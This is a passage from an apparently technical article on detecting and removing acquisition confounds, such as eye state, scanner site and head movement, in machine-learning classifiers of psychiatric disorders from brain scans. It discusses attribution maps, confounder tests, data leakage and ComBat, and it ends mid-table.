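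They call this a shortcut, which is debatable because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline carries real information about the disorder. The skull-stripping software also treated patients and controls alike, so it isn't a confound here. But the networks learned something much cruder than the tissue changes a reader might expect from an accuracy of 82%. The maps highlighted the edge of the brain, and the experiment with black-and-white images then tested whether the networks needed anything more than shape.

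Other confounds, such as drowsiness and some scanner differences, can affect the whole brain, so they may dominate the model's output without producing a peak in the attribution map. Suppose ten connections related to the disorder contribute 0.03 each to a patient's score, and 700 connections related to drowsiness contribute 0.001 each. The top ten connections would all reflect the disorder, but drowsiness would account for 70% of the total. Papers that list only the ten most important regions can't show this.

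An attribution map is least able to distinguish a confound from a disorder when both affect the same brain regions. If autism did alter visual cortex, a model that used the alteration and a model that used eye state could produce nearly the same map. In their travelling-subject study, Yamashita and colleagues found partial overlap between the effects of depression and one scanner's bias.

### Can a map reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

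Early demonstrations encouraged people to think so. In a well-known one, an attribution method revealed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the idea by building models with planted shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and in each training set they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as ignoring it if this happened less than 10% of the time.

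The researchers then compared the maps of four attribution methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted cue. On the similarity scale they used, values above 0.75 are high and values between 0.2 and 0.4 are weak. For models that relied on the tag in hand X-rays, similarity was 0.65 to 0.81. The maps can therefore confirm a visible shortcut if the analyst already suspects it and examines images that contain it. None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

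False alarms were also common. In models that ignored the tag, the maps for hand X-rays still matched the ideal map with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. For the dog photographs, similarity was 0.73 to 0.81 in models that ignored the tag and 0.71 to 0.88 in models that relied on it, so a striking object can get a high score whether or not the model relies on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When participants hadn't been told about a model's planted shortcut, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with an attribution map, so the maps made people more cautious but not enough to reject the model. Among people who knew about possible shortcuts, the median with an attribution map was still 3. It fell to 2 only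 with a method that measures how much the model relies on a concept the user names in advance.

These experiments used photographs and X-rays, so the results may differ for fMRI. But an acquisition confound is more like the blur than the tag. Nobody can see from a table of correlations whether a subject's eyes were open, and a reader who finds visual cortex highlighted can easily think of an interesting biological explanation.

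*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) continued the debate by proposing a different way to compare explanations of models with and without a shortcut. It concluded that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. Later work has also compared many maps statistically instead of inspecting single maps.

### Comparing maps between models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, OSCAR. It uses three networks: the one under test, a second trained for the same task on data where the suspected attribute is balanced across labels, and a third trained to predict the attribute itself. For each test image, the analyst averages each network's attribution scores within each region and ranks the regions. The analyst then takes each region's median rank across all images to get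 one ranking per network.

If the tested network uses the shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network. But two rankings may agree simply because both networks favour large or high-contrast regions. OSCAR therefore removes whatever each shares with the balanced network and correlates the rest. With r for the correlation between two rankings, and T, A and B for the tested, attribute and balanced networks, this partial correlation is

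(r_TA − r_TB r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)).

Suppose the tested and attribute rankings correlate at 0.8. If they correlate with the balanced ranking at 0.9 and 0.85, their partial correlation controlling for that ranking is only 0.15, so the original agreement meant little. If they correlate with it at 0.5 and 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.76.

Achara and colleagues applied the method to structural brain scans, with sex as the shortcut. In the biased training set, about 98% of the scans of healthy people came from women and about 98% of the Alzheimer's scans came from men. The partial correlation over 95 brain regions was 0.89. For photographs of faces and for chest X-rays, it was 0.76 to 0.97, depending on the network and how they divided the image. As they added counterexamples to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. They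 suggest that the negative values indicate a cue concentrated in a few places, and that the fall towards zero indicates a diffuse cue.

A probe would have missed most of this change. In the brain scans, it decoded sex almost equally well from the biased network (area under the curve 0.79) and the balanced one (0.76), although training strongly rewarded only the biased network for using sex.

OSCAR still requires somebody to name and record the attribute in advance, so it can't discover a confound that is missing from the protocol table. The brain experiment also used a far stronger imbalance than most studies have, and it tested sex rather than scanner or eye state. Balancing can also discard much of the data. In the invented study, the largest balanced subset has 40 people with open eyes and 20 with closed eyes in each diagnostic group, which leaves 120 of the 200 people.

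### Comparing maps between sites

Another approach is to look for features that stand out at every site. Chan, Yew and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating salient site-specific functional connectivity features and site-invariant biomarkers in schizophrenia*, used resting-state scans of 168 people with schizophrenia and 249 controls from four sites. Each scan was represented by the correlations between 264 brain regions. They trained networks on each site separately and on all the sites together, including one network designed to remove site differences during training. They scored the features with Integrated Gradients, using the average control as the baseline, and averaged the scores over 50 trained models.

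The connection between the transverse temporal gyrus, which processes sound, and the paracentral lobule, which is involved in movement and touch, stood out in every map. Chan and colleagues call it a site-invariant biomarker. Other connections mattered at particular sites, such as one between the transverse temporal gyrus and the cuneus, a visual area, in the COBRE dataset. In their summary, Chan and colleagues assign a connection between the paracentral lobule and visual cortex to the Singapore site alone, but they also mention it at a second site when describing the maps.

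The shared connection is unlikely to be due to chance, because each map displayed only the top 1% of features. It is also unlikely to come from a quirk of one scanner, because it appeared at all four sites. But a confound present at every site, such as medication or head movement, could still affect the connection.

Site-specific features are even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues suggest that these features may reflect local subpopulations or subtypes of the disorder. They could also come from local scanning procedures or from some samples being small. The Singapore site, with 20 patients and 18 controls, had many more site-specific features than the others.

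### Using maps to decide what to test

Maps are most useful as a source of hypotheses, since they narrow down what to examine first in a model with thousands of inputs. If a map peaks in visual cortex, it makes sense to check eye state, fixation and the stimuli. If it shows a rim around the brain, the first things to check are movement, alignment and skull-stripping. Achara and colleagues also reduced the influence of the regions their method had flagged. On the face photographs, one network's accuracy in the group where it did worst rose from 21% to 75%, which is good evidence that the map had located the shortcut. On the chest X-rays, where the cue seemed diffuse, the same step barely helped one network and slightly harmed another.

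Rahman and colleagues point out that attribution methods often disagree with each other and that neuroimaging has no agreed way to validate the maps they produce. A map therefore needs several comparisons before anyone builds a biological argument on it.

The easiest check is to compute the attribution map for an untrained network. Thomas and colleagues recalculated their maps for networks with random weights and for networks trained on shuffled labels. If a region stands out in these maps too, its score comes at least partly from the data or the attribution method and not from anything the network learned about the diagnosis. Ranking the connections by how much they vary between people also helps, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so highly variable connections tend to score high in any network.

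Repeating the training with other random seeds shows whether the map is stable. Ten runs are a reasonable minimum, and a paper should report how often each region ranked at the top. Stability rules out an accident of one training run but not a confound, which every run can learn from the same data.

Training a separate model on each site is more informative if the sites are large enough. If visual cortex has the highest attribution in the pooled data, but not at any site that told everyone the same thing about keeping their eyes open or closed, differences in instruction between sites are a likely explanation. If it also has the highest attribution at each of those sites, these differences can't be the whole cause, though patients may still have closed their eyes more or less often than controls.

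The most specific comparison is between the diagnostic model's attribution map and that of a model trained to predict the suspected confound. For eye state, the ideal training data are scans of healthy people recorded both with eyes open and with eyes closed, because diagnosis can't influence the result. For site, the analyst can train on controls alone. Both models should use the same network, atlas and attribution method. A balanced model can then serve as the reference, as in OSCAR. The similarity between the maps of two diagnostic models trained with different seeds shows how much agreement to expect when maps describe the same rule.

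Achara and colleagues calculate significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores, and shuffling does not account for this. The p-values are therefore probably too small, so the size of the correlation deserves more attention than its significance.

If the diagnostic map closely matches the eye-state map, the model may be using eye state, or the disorder may affect the same brain regions as opening the eyes. Further map comparisons cannot distinguish these explanations, but they predict different accuracy when all patients and controls have their eyes in the same state.

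## Test whether the prediction survives a change of protocol

A change of protocol can distinguish a model that uses eye state from one that uses the disorder, even when their attribution maps match. An analyst can imitate such a change with existing data by comparing only people with the same eye state or by shuffling labels. Another option is to test the model on scans from elsewhere. The table lists the tests roughly in order of the effort they require.

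| Test | What it needs | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without brain data | Protocol table, age, sex, IQ | The recorded variables predict the diagnosis as well as the scans do |
| Accuracy within strata | Predictions for held-out people | The accuracy comes only from the variable that defines the strata |
| Shuffling diagnoses within site | The same predictions | The accuracy comes only from sites having different shares of patients |
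| Confounder tests | The same predictions | The predictions depend on a recorded confound, or on nothing else |
| Unseen sites | One retraining per site | The model works only at sites it has seen |
| The other eye state | Several sites of each kind | The model works in only one eye state |
| Independent cohort | New scans | The model fits one collection of data and no other |

### A baseline without brain data

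The baseline is the small classifier trained on the protocol table, with age, sex and, where available, IQ added to its inputs. It should use the same training and test participants as the brain model.

The best-known demonstration comes from the 2011 ADHD-200 competition, in which teams used resting-state scans to classify people as controls or as having one of two types of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Brown and colleagues (2012), in *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, tried many imaging methods and then entered a logistic classifier that used only site, age, sex, handedness and three IQ scores. It was right 62.5% of the time and scored 124 points out of 195, more than any of the other 20 teams.

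Part of that success may have come from site, since two ADHD-200 centres contributed only controls. IQ, by contrast, may differ between the groups because of the disorder, so the result doesn't prove that the imaging models relied on shortcuts. It does mean that none of the teams had shown that a scan adds anything to basic information collected without one.

When the two accuracies are close, comparing the models person by person is more useful. If only the brain model is right for 30 people and only the baseline is right for 26, the brain model leads by four people. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √56, or seven.

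Some studies add the non-brain variables to the brain data instead. Dong, Batalle and Deprez (2024), in *Reproducible comparison and interpretation of machine learning classifiers to predict autism*, gave their models age, sex, IQ and measures of movement and image quality on top of connectivity, and found no significant gain. Either these variables carry little information about the diagnosis, or the connectivity data already contain that information. Only a baseline trained on the variables alone can distinguish the two explanations.

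### Accuracy within strata

The next test needs no new model. The analyst divides the held-out people by the suspected confound and calculates accuracy in each group, or stratum. Here is the result for the invented study of 100 patients and 100 controls, using the model that classifies everyone with open eyes as a patient.

| | Patients correct | Controls correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
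| Eyes open | 80 of 80 | 0 of 40 | 67% | 50% |
| Eyes closed | 0 of 20 | 60 of 60 | 75% | 50% |
| Everyone | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 70% | 70% |

The model predicts the same label for everyone within each eye state, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Its ordinary accuracy is still 67% and 75%, because most people with open eyes are patients and most people with closed eyes are controls. A paper that reports similar accuracy for eyes open and eyes closed therefore shows very little unless it uses balanced accuracy or the area under the curve.

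The other invented model, which uses a real feature of the disorder, would keep a balanced accuracy of about 70% in both strata. A model that uses both signals would score between 50% and 70%, and that score is the one to report.

Strata quickly become small. Only 20 patients in the example had their eyes closed, so a model's accuracy on them has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Dividing by site and movement as well would leave many cells empty. Stratifying also depends on accurate records. If "eyes open" refers to the instruction, and patients dozed off more than controls, a model can still use closed eyes to identify patients within that stratum.

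### Shuffling diagnoses within site

A permutation test shows how accurate a model would look if its predictions had nothing to do with the diagnosis. The analyst shuffles the diagnoses many times, recalculates the accuracy after each shuffle, and counts how many shuffles give an accuracy at least as high as the original. If k of N shuffles do, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1).

The usual permutation test shuffles diagnoses across the whole sample, which makes a model that detects only the site look impressive. Suppose again that the invented study has two sites. One scanned 80 patients and 40 controls with their eyes open, and the other scanned 20 patients and 60 controls with their eyes closed. The model calls everyone at the first site a patient and everyone at the second a control, so it is right 70% of the time. When the analyst shuffles diagnoses across all 200 people, accuracy averages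 50% and rarely exceeds 60%, so the real 70% is highly significant.

Shuffling the labels only within each site gives a p-value of 1. Each shuffle leaves 80 patients at the first site and 60 controls at the second, so the model scores exactly 70% every time. Its predictions contain no information about diagnosis beyond the share of patients at each site.

This version does not detect confounds within a site. Autistic participants moved more than controls in both ABIDE releases, so a model that relies on movement would easily outperform the within-site shuffles. Shuffling within combinations of site, eye state and movement band would control for more confounds but leave smaller groups.

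### The partial and full confounder tests

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) turns this idea into two general tests that also handle continuous variables such as movement. Here, y is the diagnosis, ŷ is the model's prediction and c is the confound.

- The partial confounder test has the null hypothesis that ŷ and c are independent given y. Rejecting it means that, among people with the same diagnosis, the predictions still vary with the confound.
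- The full confounder test has the null hypothesis that ŷ and y are independent given c. Rejecting it means that, among people with the same value of the confound, the predictions still vary with the diagnosis.

The partial test conditions on the diagnosis because patients may move more than controls. If they do, even a model that ignores movement will give higher scores to people who move more, since more of them are patients.

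The partial test makes many shuffled copies of the confound that keep its relation to the diagnosis. For eye state, the software shuffles the values among the patients and, separately, among the controls. For movement, it first estimates how movement depends on diagnosis, then makes swaps between people that fit this estimate more likely. It calculates R², the share of variation that the predictions and the confound have in common, for the real data and for each copy. The p-value is the share of copies whose R² is at least as large as the real one. The full test works the same way but shuffles the diagnosis. Neither test requires retraining the model.

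The invented models show how to read the two results together.

| Partial test | Full test | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Does not reject | The confound could account for all of the accuracy | The eye-state model |
| Rejects | Rejects | The predictions follow the confound and also something else | A model that combines eye state and the disorder |
| Does not reject | Rejects | No detectable dependence on this confound | The model that uses the disorder |
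| Does not reject | Does not reject | A weak model or too few people | A model that guesses |

Spisak applied the partial test to a simple linear classifier that predicted autism from the connectivity of 866 people in ABIDE. The full-test results come from an earlier version of the paper, Spisak (2021), *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*.

| Confound | R² with diagnosis | R² with predictions | Partial test | Full test |
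|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.019 | 0.169 | p < 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 |
| Head movement | 0.028 | 0.111 | p < 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 |

The model's predictions were more strongly associated with the centre (0.169) than with the diagnosis they were meant to predict (0.126), though neither centre nor movement fully explained them. A variable with many categories, such as centre, always explains a little by chance, but not nearly enough to account for this result.

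The model's dependence on the centre more likely comes from each scanner shifting the scores of everyone at that centre up or down than from the model using the centre as a shortcut. In ABIDE, the centre is only weakly related to the diagnosis, so a model gains little from it. Predictions for Carnegie Mellon, Leuven and Groningen were badly off in this way, and Spisak warns that such a model might call every participant from one centre a control. This kind of bias can lower accuracy. The partial test detects dependence on a confound, but the analyst still has to work out whether that dependence raises or lowers accuracy.

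The movement result is ambiguous for another reason. Among people with the same diagnosis, those who moved more got higher autism scores. The model may be detecting the effect of movement on the scan, but people with more pronounced autism may move more. In that case, even a model that measured autism perfectly would fail the partial test.

A model's predictions can depend on the scan date even in a project with one protocol. Spisak also tested a model that predicted fluid intelligence in 999 healthy people from the Human Connectome Project, and its predictions depended on when in the project each person was scanned (p < 0.0001). People recruited later may have differed from those recruited earlier, or the scans may have changed.

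The partial test is fairly sensitive. In simulations with 1,000 people, it detected a confound that accounted for about 4% of the variation in predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 people, the confound had to account for about 12% for the test to detect it in 75% to 98% of runs. A negative result in a small study is therefore only weak evidence that the predictions are free of confounding. Partial rank correlation, a more familiar method, gave too many false positives when the data were even slightly non-normal or nonlinear. Spisak's tests avoided this problem except when the distribution was extremely skewed.

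Both tests cover only recorded confounds. If the full test rejects for centre, something besides centre links the predictions to the diagnosis, but it could be movement, medication or sleep. Mixed results are also common. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* found that total intracranial volume did not fully explain any of its models but partly biased most of them.

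### Unseen sites and the other eye state

In leave-one-site-out testing, the analyst trains the model on all sites but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every site. Every step that learns from data has to use only the training sites, including choosing the features, scaling them and setting the cut-off between patient and control.

Accuracy at the unseen site depends both on how well the model ranks patients above controls and on where its cutoff falls. In the earlier example, a scanner difference raised the same correlation by 0.20 at a second site. A model trained at the first site would call nearly everyone at the second a patient. It would do no better than guessing there, yet still rank patients above controls as well as before. The area under the ROC curve, calculated within the unseen site, measures only the ranking. A fall in accuracy alone therefore means the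 scanner has shifted the model's scores, while a fall in both measures means the rule the model learned doesn't transfer.

Pooling the predictions from all the left-out sites before calculating the area would mix the two again, so the area should be calculated within each site and then averaged. Values from small sites are noisy. At a site with 25 people, a model whose true accuracy is 70% will often score from 52% to 88%.

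A left-out site may use the same protocol as the training sites. If its patients also had their eyes open more often than its controls, the eye-state model would do well there. It therefore makes sense to group sites by protocol. ABIDE contains sites that scanned with eyes open and sites that scanned with eyes closed, so an analyst can train on one group, test on the other, and then swap them.

Training only at sites that told people to keep their eyes open also prevents the model from using the instruction to predict the diagnosis, since everyone received the same one. If patients at those sites closed their eyes more than they should have, the model can still learn to use that behaviour, but it will be of little use at sites where everyone closed their eyes.

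A drop in accuracy at the eyes-closed sites may not come from eye state, because sites with different eye instructions also differ in scanner, age range and much else, and training on half the sites means training on fewer people. The right comparison is a model trained on the same number of people from some of the eyes-open sites and tested on the other eyes-open sites. If it scores 64% there and 57% at the eyes-closed sites, only that seven-point difference might come from eye state, not the full 15-point drop from, say, 72% in an ordinary mixed split.

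### Leakage

All of these tests assume that the people in the test set had no influence on the model. Any such influence is leakage. The most damaging common form occurs when researchers select features using the full sample before splitting it into training and test sets.

A calculation with pure noise shows how bad this can get. Suppose we replace the 6,670 correlations of each of the 200 people in the invented study with random numbers, so that nothing in the data relates to the diagnosis. We pick the 100 features that best separate all the patients from all the controls. Then we run five-fold cross-validation, in which we train on four-fifths of the people, test on the remaining fifth, and rotate until everyone has been tested once. A classifier that weights each feature by the difference between the groups would be right about 95% of the time in cross-validation, but only half the time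 on new people.

The cross-validation result is inflated even though no test person is in the training set, because each of the 100 features was selected partly because it happened to fit the test people. The inflation in a brain study would be smaller, since the calculation treats the features as independent and real correlations overlap a great deal.

*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt et al., 2024) measured the effect of leakage on real connectivity data. Choosing connections using only the training participants gave a correlation of 0.01 between predicted and actual scores for attention problems. Choosing them using the full sample raised the correlation to 0.48. For age, which connectivity predicts well without leakage, the correlation rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. Leakage inflates results most when the real signal is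 weak, and psychiatric diagnosis is closer to attention problems than to age in this respect. Having copies of the same person in both the training and test sets also inflated the results badly, and the effects of leakage were worse in small samples.

Leakage also happens when researchers tune a model on the same scans they report results on. Dong and colleagues kept separate scans for tuning and testing, so their results give an idea of the size of the effect. One of their networks scored 73.1% on the tuning scans and 67.5% on the test scans. Adjusting for site on the full sample can also cause leakage.

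A permutation test can expose leakage if the analyst shuffles the diagnoses first and then reruns the whole analysis, including feature selection. In the noise example, accuracy with shuffled diagnoses would also be about 95%. Shuffling after feature selection would miss the problem, because the features were already chosen using the real diagnoses.

### What autism classifiers keep

Early single-site studies were encouraging, and one with 40 autistic people and 40 controls reached about 80% accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *Multisite functional connectivity MRI classification of autism*, applied much the same method to 964 people from 16 ABIDE sites and got 60.0%. They left out one person at a time and, correctly, chose the connections afresh each time without that person. But they kept the rest of the person's site in the training data and used it to adjust for the scanner, so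 they did not test the model on unseen sites, where accuracy could have been lower.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between people scanned with eyes open and those scanned with eyes closed. The adjustment for site would also have removed most of any difference in eye instructions between sites, so these instructions are an unlikely source of the 60% accuracy. Accuracy was higher at sites with longer scans (r = 0.55), which suggests that noise in short scans reduced accuracy.

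Later papers reported much higher figures on the same collection. Dong and colleagues ran five kinds of model on the same 870 people from ABIDE I with the same splits. The best result was 72.2%, from a network that links people scanned at the same site, and an ordinary support vector machine came within two points of it. One design with a published result of 81% reached at most 71.3% in this comparison, and another with a published result of 85% reached at most 69.8%. They conclude that differences in participants, input data and evaluation methods explain the spread in published results better than the choice of model does.

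Even 72% may be too high an estimate for a new hospital, because every site appeared in both the training and test sets. The paper also describes choosing 4,000 connections before it describes the split, and doesn't say whether the choice was repeated within each training set.

The strongest evidence comes from a blind competition in 2018, described in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (Traut, Heuer and colleagues, 2022). The organisers gave teams 1,150 scans from ABIDE and kept 967 others hidden on a server. Teams submitted code, and the organisers combined the ten best entries into one predictor, which had an area under the curve of 0.80 on the hidden set. The area was 0.79 with functional scans alone and 0.66 with anatomical scans alone.

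Entries with an area between 0.6 and 0.8 on the public scans did about equally well on the hidden ones, but those above 0.8 did not keep their lead. The deep-learning entries overfitted most. Nobody had an incentive to cheat, since only the hidden scans counted for the prizes. Hundreds of small decisions, each made because it improved the public score, were enough to cause overfitting.

The organisers then tested the combined predictor on 628 people from EU-AIMS, a European project that was not part of the competition, and the area under the curve fell to 0.72. They suspect that differences in IQ caused the drop. Age is another possible cause. In the hidden set the controls were on average six years older than the autistic participants (20.6 against 14.6), whereas in EU-AIMS the two groups were nearly the same age. The training set was balanced for age, so age did not directly help the models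 separate the groups during training. But if the predictor still tended to rate younger brains as slightly more likely to be autistic, the age gap would have raised its score on the hidden set.

The competition also shows how easily the same person can end up in both sets. After it closed, Traut and colleagues discovered that they had forgotten to remove 56 participants from a Paris hospital who were also in ABIDE. They removed them from the hidden set for their later analyses so that the overlap would not inflate the scores.

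A less visible overlap probably affects a paper that built on the competition's data. Mellema, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible neuroimaging features for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder with machine learning*, trained networks on 80% of 915 people from the competition and reported an area under the curve of 0.80 on the rest. They tested their best network on ABIDE I and ABIDE II as external datasets and got 0.86 and 0.79. The ABIDE I result needs checking because models don't usually do better on external data than on held-out people from their own dataset. According to Traut and colleagues, the competition's public scans all came from ABIDE, and Mellema and colleagues tested on everyone in ABIDE with both kinds of scan. If both points are right, some 730 of their 1,806 "external" people could have been in the training set.

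Mellema and colleagues suggest that the samples differ in sex ratio, and report that the competition data are half female. But according to the counts in Traut and colleagues' paper, the public set is 20% female, about the same as ABIDE, which again suggests that the two sets contain the same people.

Tests that hold out whole sites do not always give lower figures. In their review of earlier ABIDE work, Mellema and colleagues quote 64% to 68% for models trained on a mix of sites and 72% to 80% for studies that held out whole sites. These studies used different people and methods, so comparing them cannot show how an unseen site affects a model's performance. Measuring that effect requires running both tests on the same model.

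Recent results on ABIDE I are even further apart. Vidya and colleagues reported 98.2% in 2025, while Tao and colleagues in 2026 could hardly predict autism from the output of two large pretrained models. Those models had not been trained on diagnosis, so some gap is to be expected. But when Dong and colleagues tested five quite different designs in the same way, all five scored within a few points of each other. The 98.2% result is 26 points above the best of them, and that difference needs an explanation other than a better network.

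### Do the group differences replicate?

A classifier can fail because it is a poor one. A simpler question is whether autistic people and controls differ in the same way from one sample to the next. Two large studies published in 2019 seem to disagree on this.

King and colleagues compared 579 autistic people and 823 controls from 25 ABIDE samples, using eight ways of analysing connectivity. No method gave consistent results across sites. Connectivity in autism was mostly lower at some sites and mostly higher at others. Only one site had differences in overall connectivity that survived correction for multiple tests. ABIDE I as a whole showed widespread decreases, and ABIDE II showed few.

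To find the cause, they then measured how well each site's group differences matched those in the rest of the data, and tested whether this match correlated with any of seven factors, including age, movement and eye state. Only the number of people at the site had a significant correlation (r = 0.65). With so few sites, they could easily have missed a real effect of eye state.

Small samples alone would produce much of this inconsistency. If the true difference were 0.2 standard deviations at every site and each site had 28 people per group, which is about the average here, the measured difference would still have the wrong sign at more than one site in five.

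In *Patients with autism spectrum disorders display reproducible functional connectivity alterations*, Holiga, Hipp and colleagues (2019) summed each voxel's correlations above 0.25 with all other voxels. They searched for group differences in 394 people from EU-AIMS, fixed the regions they found, and tested them in ABIDE I, ABIDE II and a single-centre French cohort of 59. Autistic people had higher values in parietal and prefrontal regions in all three (p = 0.011, 0.01 and below 0.001). The lower values found in EU-AIMS in regions for touch and movement replicated in ABIDE I and the French cohort but not in ABIDE II.

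The two studies share most of their data, so they can't really contradict each other about the brain. Both are consistent with a weak average difference that is detectable in samples of hundreds of people but not in a few dozen. King and colleagues found consistent results only in large samples. They note that Holiga and colleagues' effects exceeded 0.8 standard deviations for some measures in EU-AIMS and the French cohort, but were about 0.2 in ABIDE. A cut-off halfway between the groups would classify 66% of people correctly with a difference of 0.8 and 54% with a difference of 0.2. Holiga and colleagues say that the overlap with controls is too large for diagnosis.

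Replication in four cohorts makes it very unlikely that the result is an artifact of one scanner, and the EU-AIMS results barely changed after controlling for movement. But replication does not rule out a confound that accompanies autism at every site. If autistic participants were more anxious in the scanner, or dozed less, the same pattern could appear in both Paris and Utah. One of the regions with higher values extended into primary visual cortex, where it would matter most whether participants' eyes were open or closed.

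Differences between study sites and choices of method also confounded an attempt to replicate a proposed anatomical marker of autism, according to The Transmitter's *Brain imaging do-over offers clues to field's replication problem*.

### What a failed transfer leaves open

A model can fail at a new site for reasons other than having learned the scan protocol. The test may have been too small, or the scanner may have shifted the scale of the model's scores, which the area under the curve within that site will reveal. A rule can also reflect something real and still fail to transfer.

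A real difference between groups may appear only under one protocol. For example, Guerreiro and colleagues found weaker visual connections in blind people only when participants had their eyes closed. A classifier of blindness trained on eyes-closed scans would probably fail on eyes-open scans. That failure would not show that it had only detected closed eyes, because everyone in its training data had their eyes closed.

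A difference may also depend on who takes part. Holiga and colleagues failed to replicate their result only in ABIDE II, whose participants were about three and a half years younger than those in EU-AIMS and ABIDE I. In all three cohorts that included children, a related measure of reduced connectivity separated the groups less well in children than in adolescents and adults, although a formal test found no significant effect of age. Medication could also matter, since autistic people in EU-AIMS who took psychiatric drugs were closer to controls in the regions with raised connectivity.

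An analyst can retrain the model at the new site to tell these cases from a shortcut. If the same connections separate the groups there in the same direction, the original model probably failed because of scale or noise. If they separate the groups in the opposite direction, the original rule was most likely specific to the first site. If they don't separate the groups at all, the populations or protocols need to be matched before anyone can say more.

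The most informative data would come from patients and controls who each have two scans, one with eyes open and one with eyes closed. Neither the scanner nor recruitment could then explain a change between a person's two scans. A group difference that appears in both conditions can't depend on eye state. If it appears in only one, it may still be useful, provided the paper names that condition.

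## Remove the acquisition signal, and check what went with it

Few datasets contain patients and controls who each had one scan with eyes open and one with eyes closed, so most analysts try to remove the acquisition signal from the scans they already have. How well this works depends mainly on how strongly the scanning condition is correlated with the diagnosis. If the two are independent, removal is fairly safe but often changes little. Removing the acquisition signal tends to remove the diagnostic signal too when nearly all patients were scanned under one condition and nearly all controls under the other.

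### Balance the sample or adjust the features

Balancing leaves the acquisition signal in the scans but breaks its link with the diagnosis. The analyst keeps a subset in which patients and controls have the same mix of eye states, or pairs each patient with a control who moved about as much. In the invented study of 100 patients and 100 controls, matching the mix of eye states leaves 120 people. Weighting keeps all 200, but the 20 patients with closed eyes have to carry 40% of their group's weight to give both groups 60% open eyes. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) warns that selecting people can falsely raise test accuracy by discarding those who are hard to classify. It is safer to balance only the training set and report accuracy within strata for everyone in the test set.

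Confound regression changes the features instead. For each connection, the analyst fits a linear regression that predicts its strength from the confounds, then subtracts the prediction. If a connection's strength rises by 0.4 per millimetre of movement, the analyst subtracts 0.04 for someone who moved 0.1 mm more than average. This removes only the linear effect on each connection separately.

For site, the usual method is ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic developed for gene-expression data in 2007. It gives each site its own shift and scale for every connection:

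connectivity = α + Xβ + γ + δ × noise.

Here α is the overall average, X contains the characteristics to preserve, such as age, and β contains their effects. The site's shift is γ and its scale is δ. The adjusted value is

(connectivity − α − Xβ − γ) / δ + α + Xβ.

Because the formula adds Xβ back at the end, the effects of the variables in X stay in the data. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* includes head movement in X, along with age, sex and education, so its adjustment preserves the effect of movement, and removing that effect takes a separate step.

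ComBat also shrinks its estimates, because a shift calculated from a few people is unreliable. It pulls each connection's shift towards the site's average shift over all connections, and pulls harder at small sites. Suppose a site's average shift is 0.2 standard deviations, the variance of its shifts across connections is 0.05, and one connection's measured shift is 0.6. ComBat uses about 0.4 for that connection if the site has 20 people, and 0.56 if it has 200.

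### Train against the site, or erase it afterwards

Adversarial training removes the site signal while the network is learning. A second network learns to predict the site from the first network's internal features, and the first network learns to predict the diagnosis while making the second one fail. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete applied this to scanner differences in MRI in 2021. In 2020, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl had proposed a version that allows for a real relationship between the confound and the diagnosis.

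Wen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Confounding Factors-Inhibition Adversarial Learning Framework for Multi-site fMRI Mental Disorder Identification*, used the method on functional connectivity. Their network, *MSalNET*, alternates between two steps. It first trains the second network to predict a set of numbers that summarise each site. It then trains the diagnostic network to minimise

diagnosis error + α / site error,

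where α here sets how strongly the network avoids site information. The second term shrinks as the site becomes harder to predict.

| | ABIDE diagnosis | ABIDE site | ADHD-200 diagnosis | ADHD-200 site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 21.4% | 65.7% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial training | 75.6% | 15.8% | 68.9% | 36.9% |

On ABIDE, always guessing the largest site would be right about 17% of the time, so little site information seems to remain. But Wen and colleagues put people from every site in both the training and test sets, so the result does not show that the model works at a new site. Blocking a useful shortcut should lower accuracy at familiar sites, but here accuracy rose. Adversarial training probably helped by reducing overfitting, since the gap between training and test error also narrowed. The researchers chose the settings with the highest accuracy and describe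 no separate set of scans for tuning, so some of the three-point gain may come from how they chose the settings.

Linear erasure works on a network that has already been trained. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the analyst trains a linear classifier to predict site from the network's features, removes the directions in feature space that the classifier uses, and repeats. For a single direction w of length 1, each person's features x become

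x − (x · w)w.

A related method, LEACE, calculates in one step the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the site. Neither method guarantees that a non-linear classifier will fail.

### When site and diagnosis go together

In a small example of what can go wrong, site A scanned 90 patients and 10 controls, and site B scanned 10 patients and 90 controls. A connection's strength averages 0.40 in patients and 0.30 in controls, and the two scanners are identical. An analyst who doesn't know the scanners are identical subtracts each site's average, which is 0.39 at site A and 0.31 at site B. This is ComBat's shift without shrinkage and with diagnosis left out of the covariates X.

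| | Site A | Site B | Both sites together |
|---|---|---|---|
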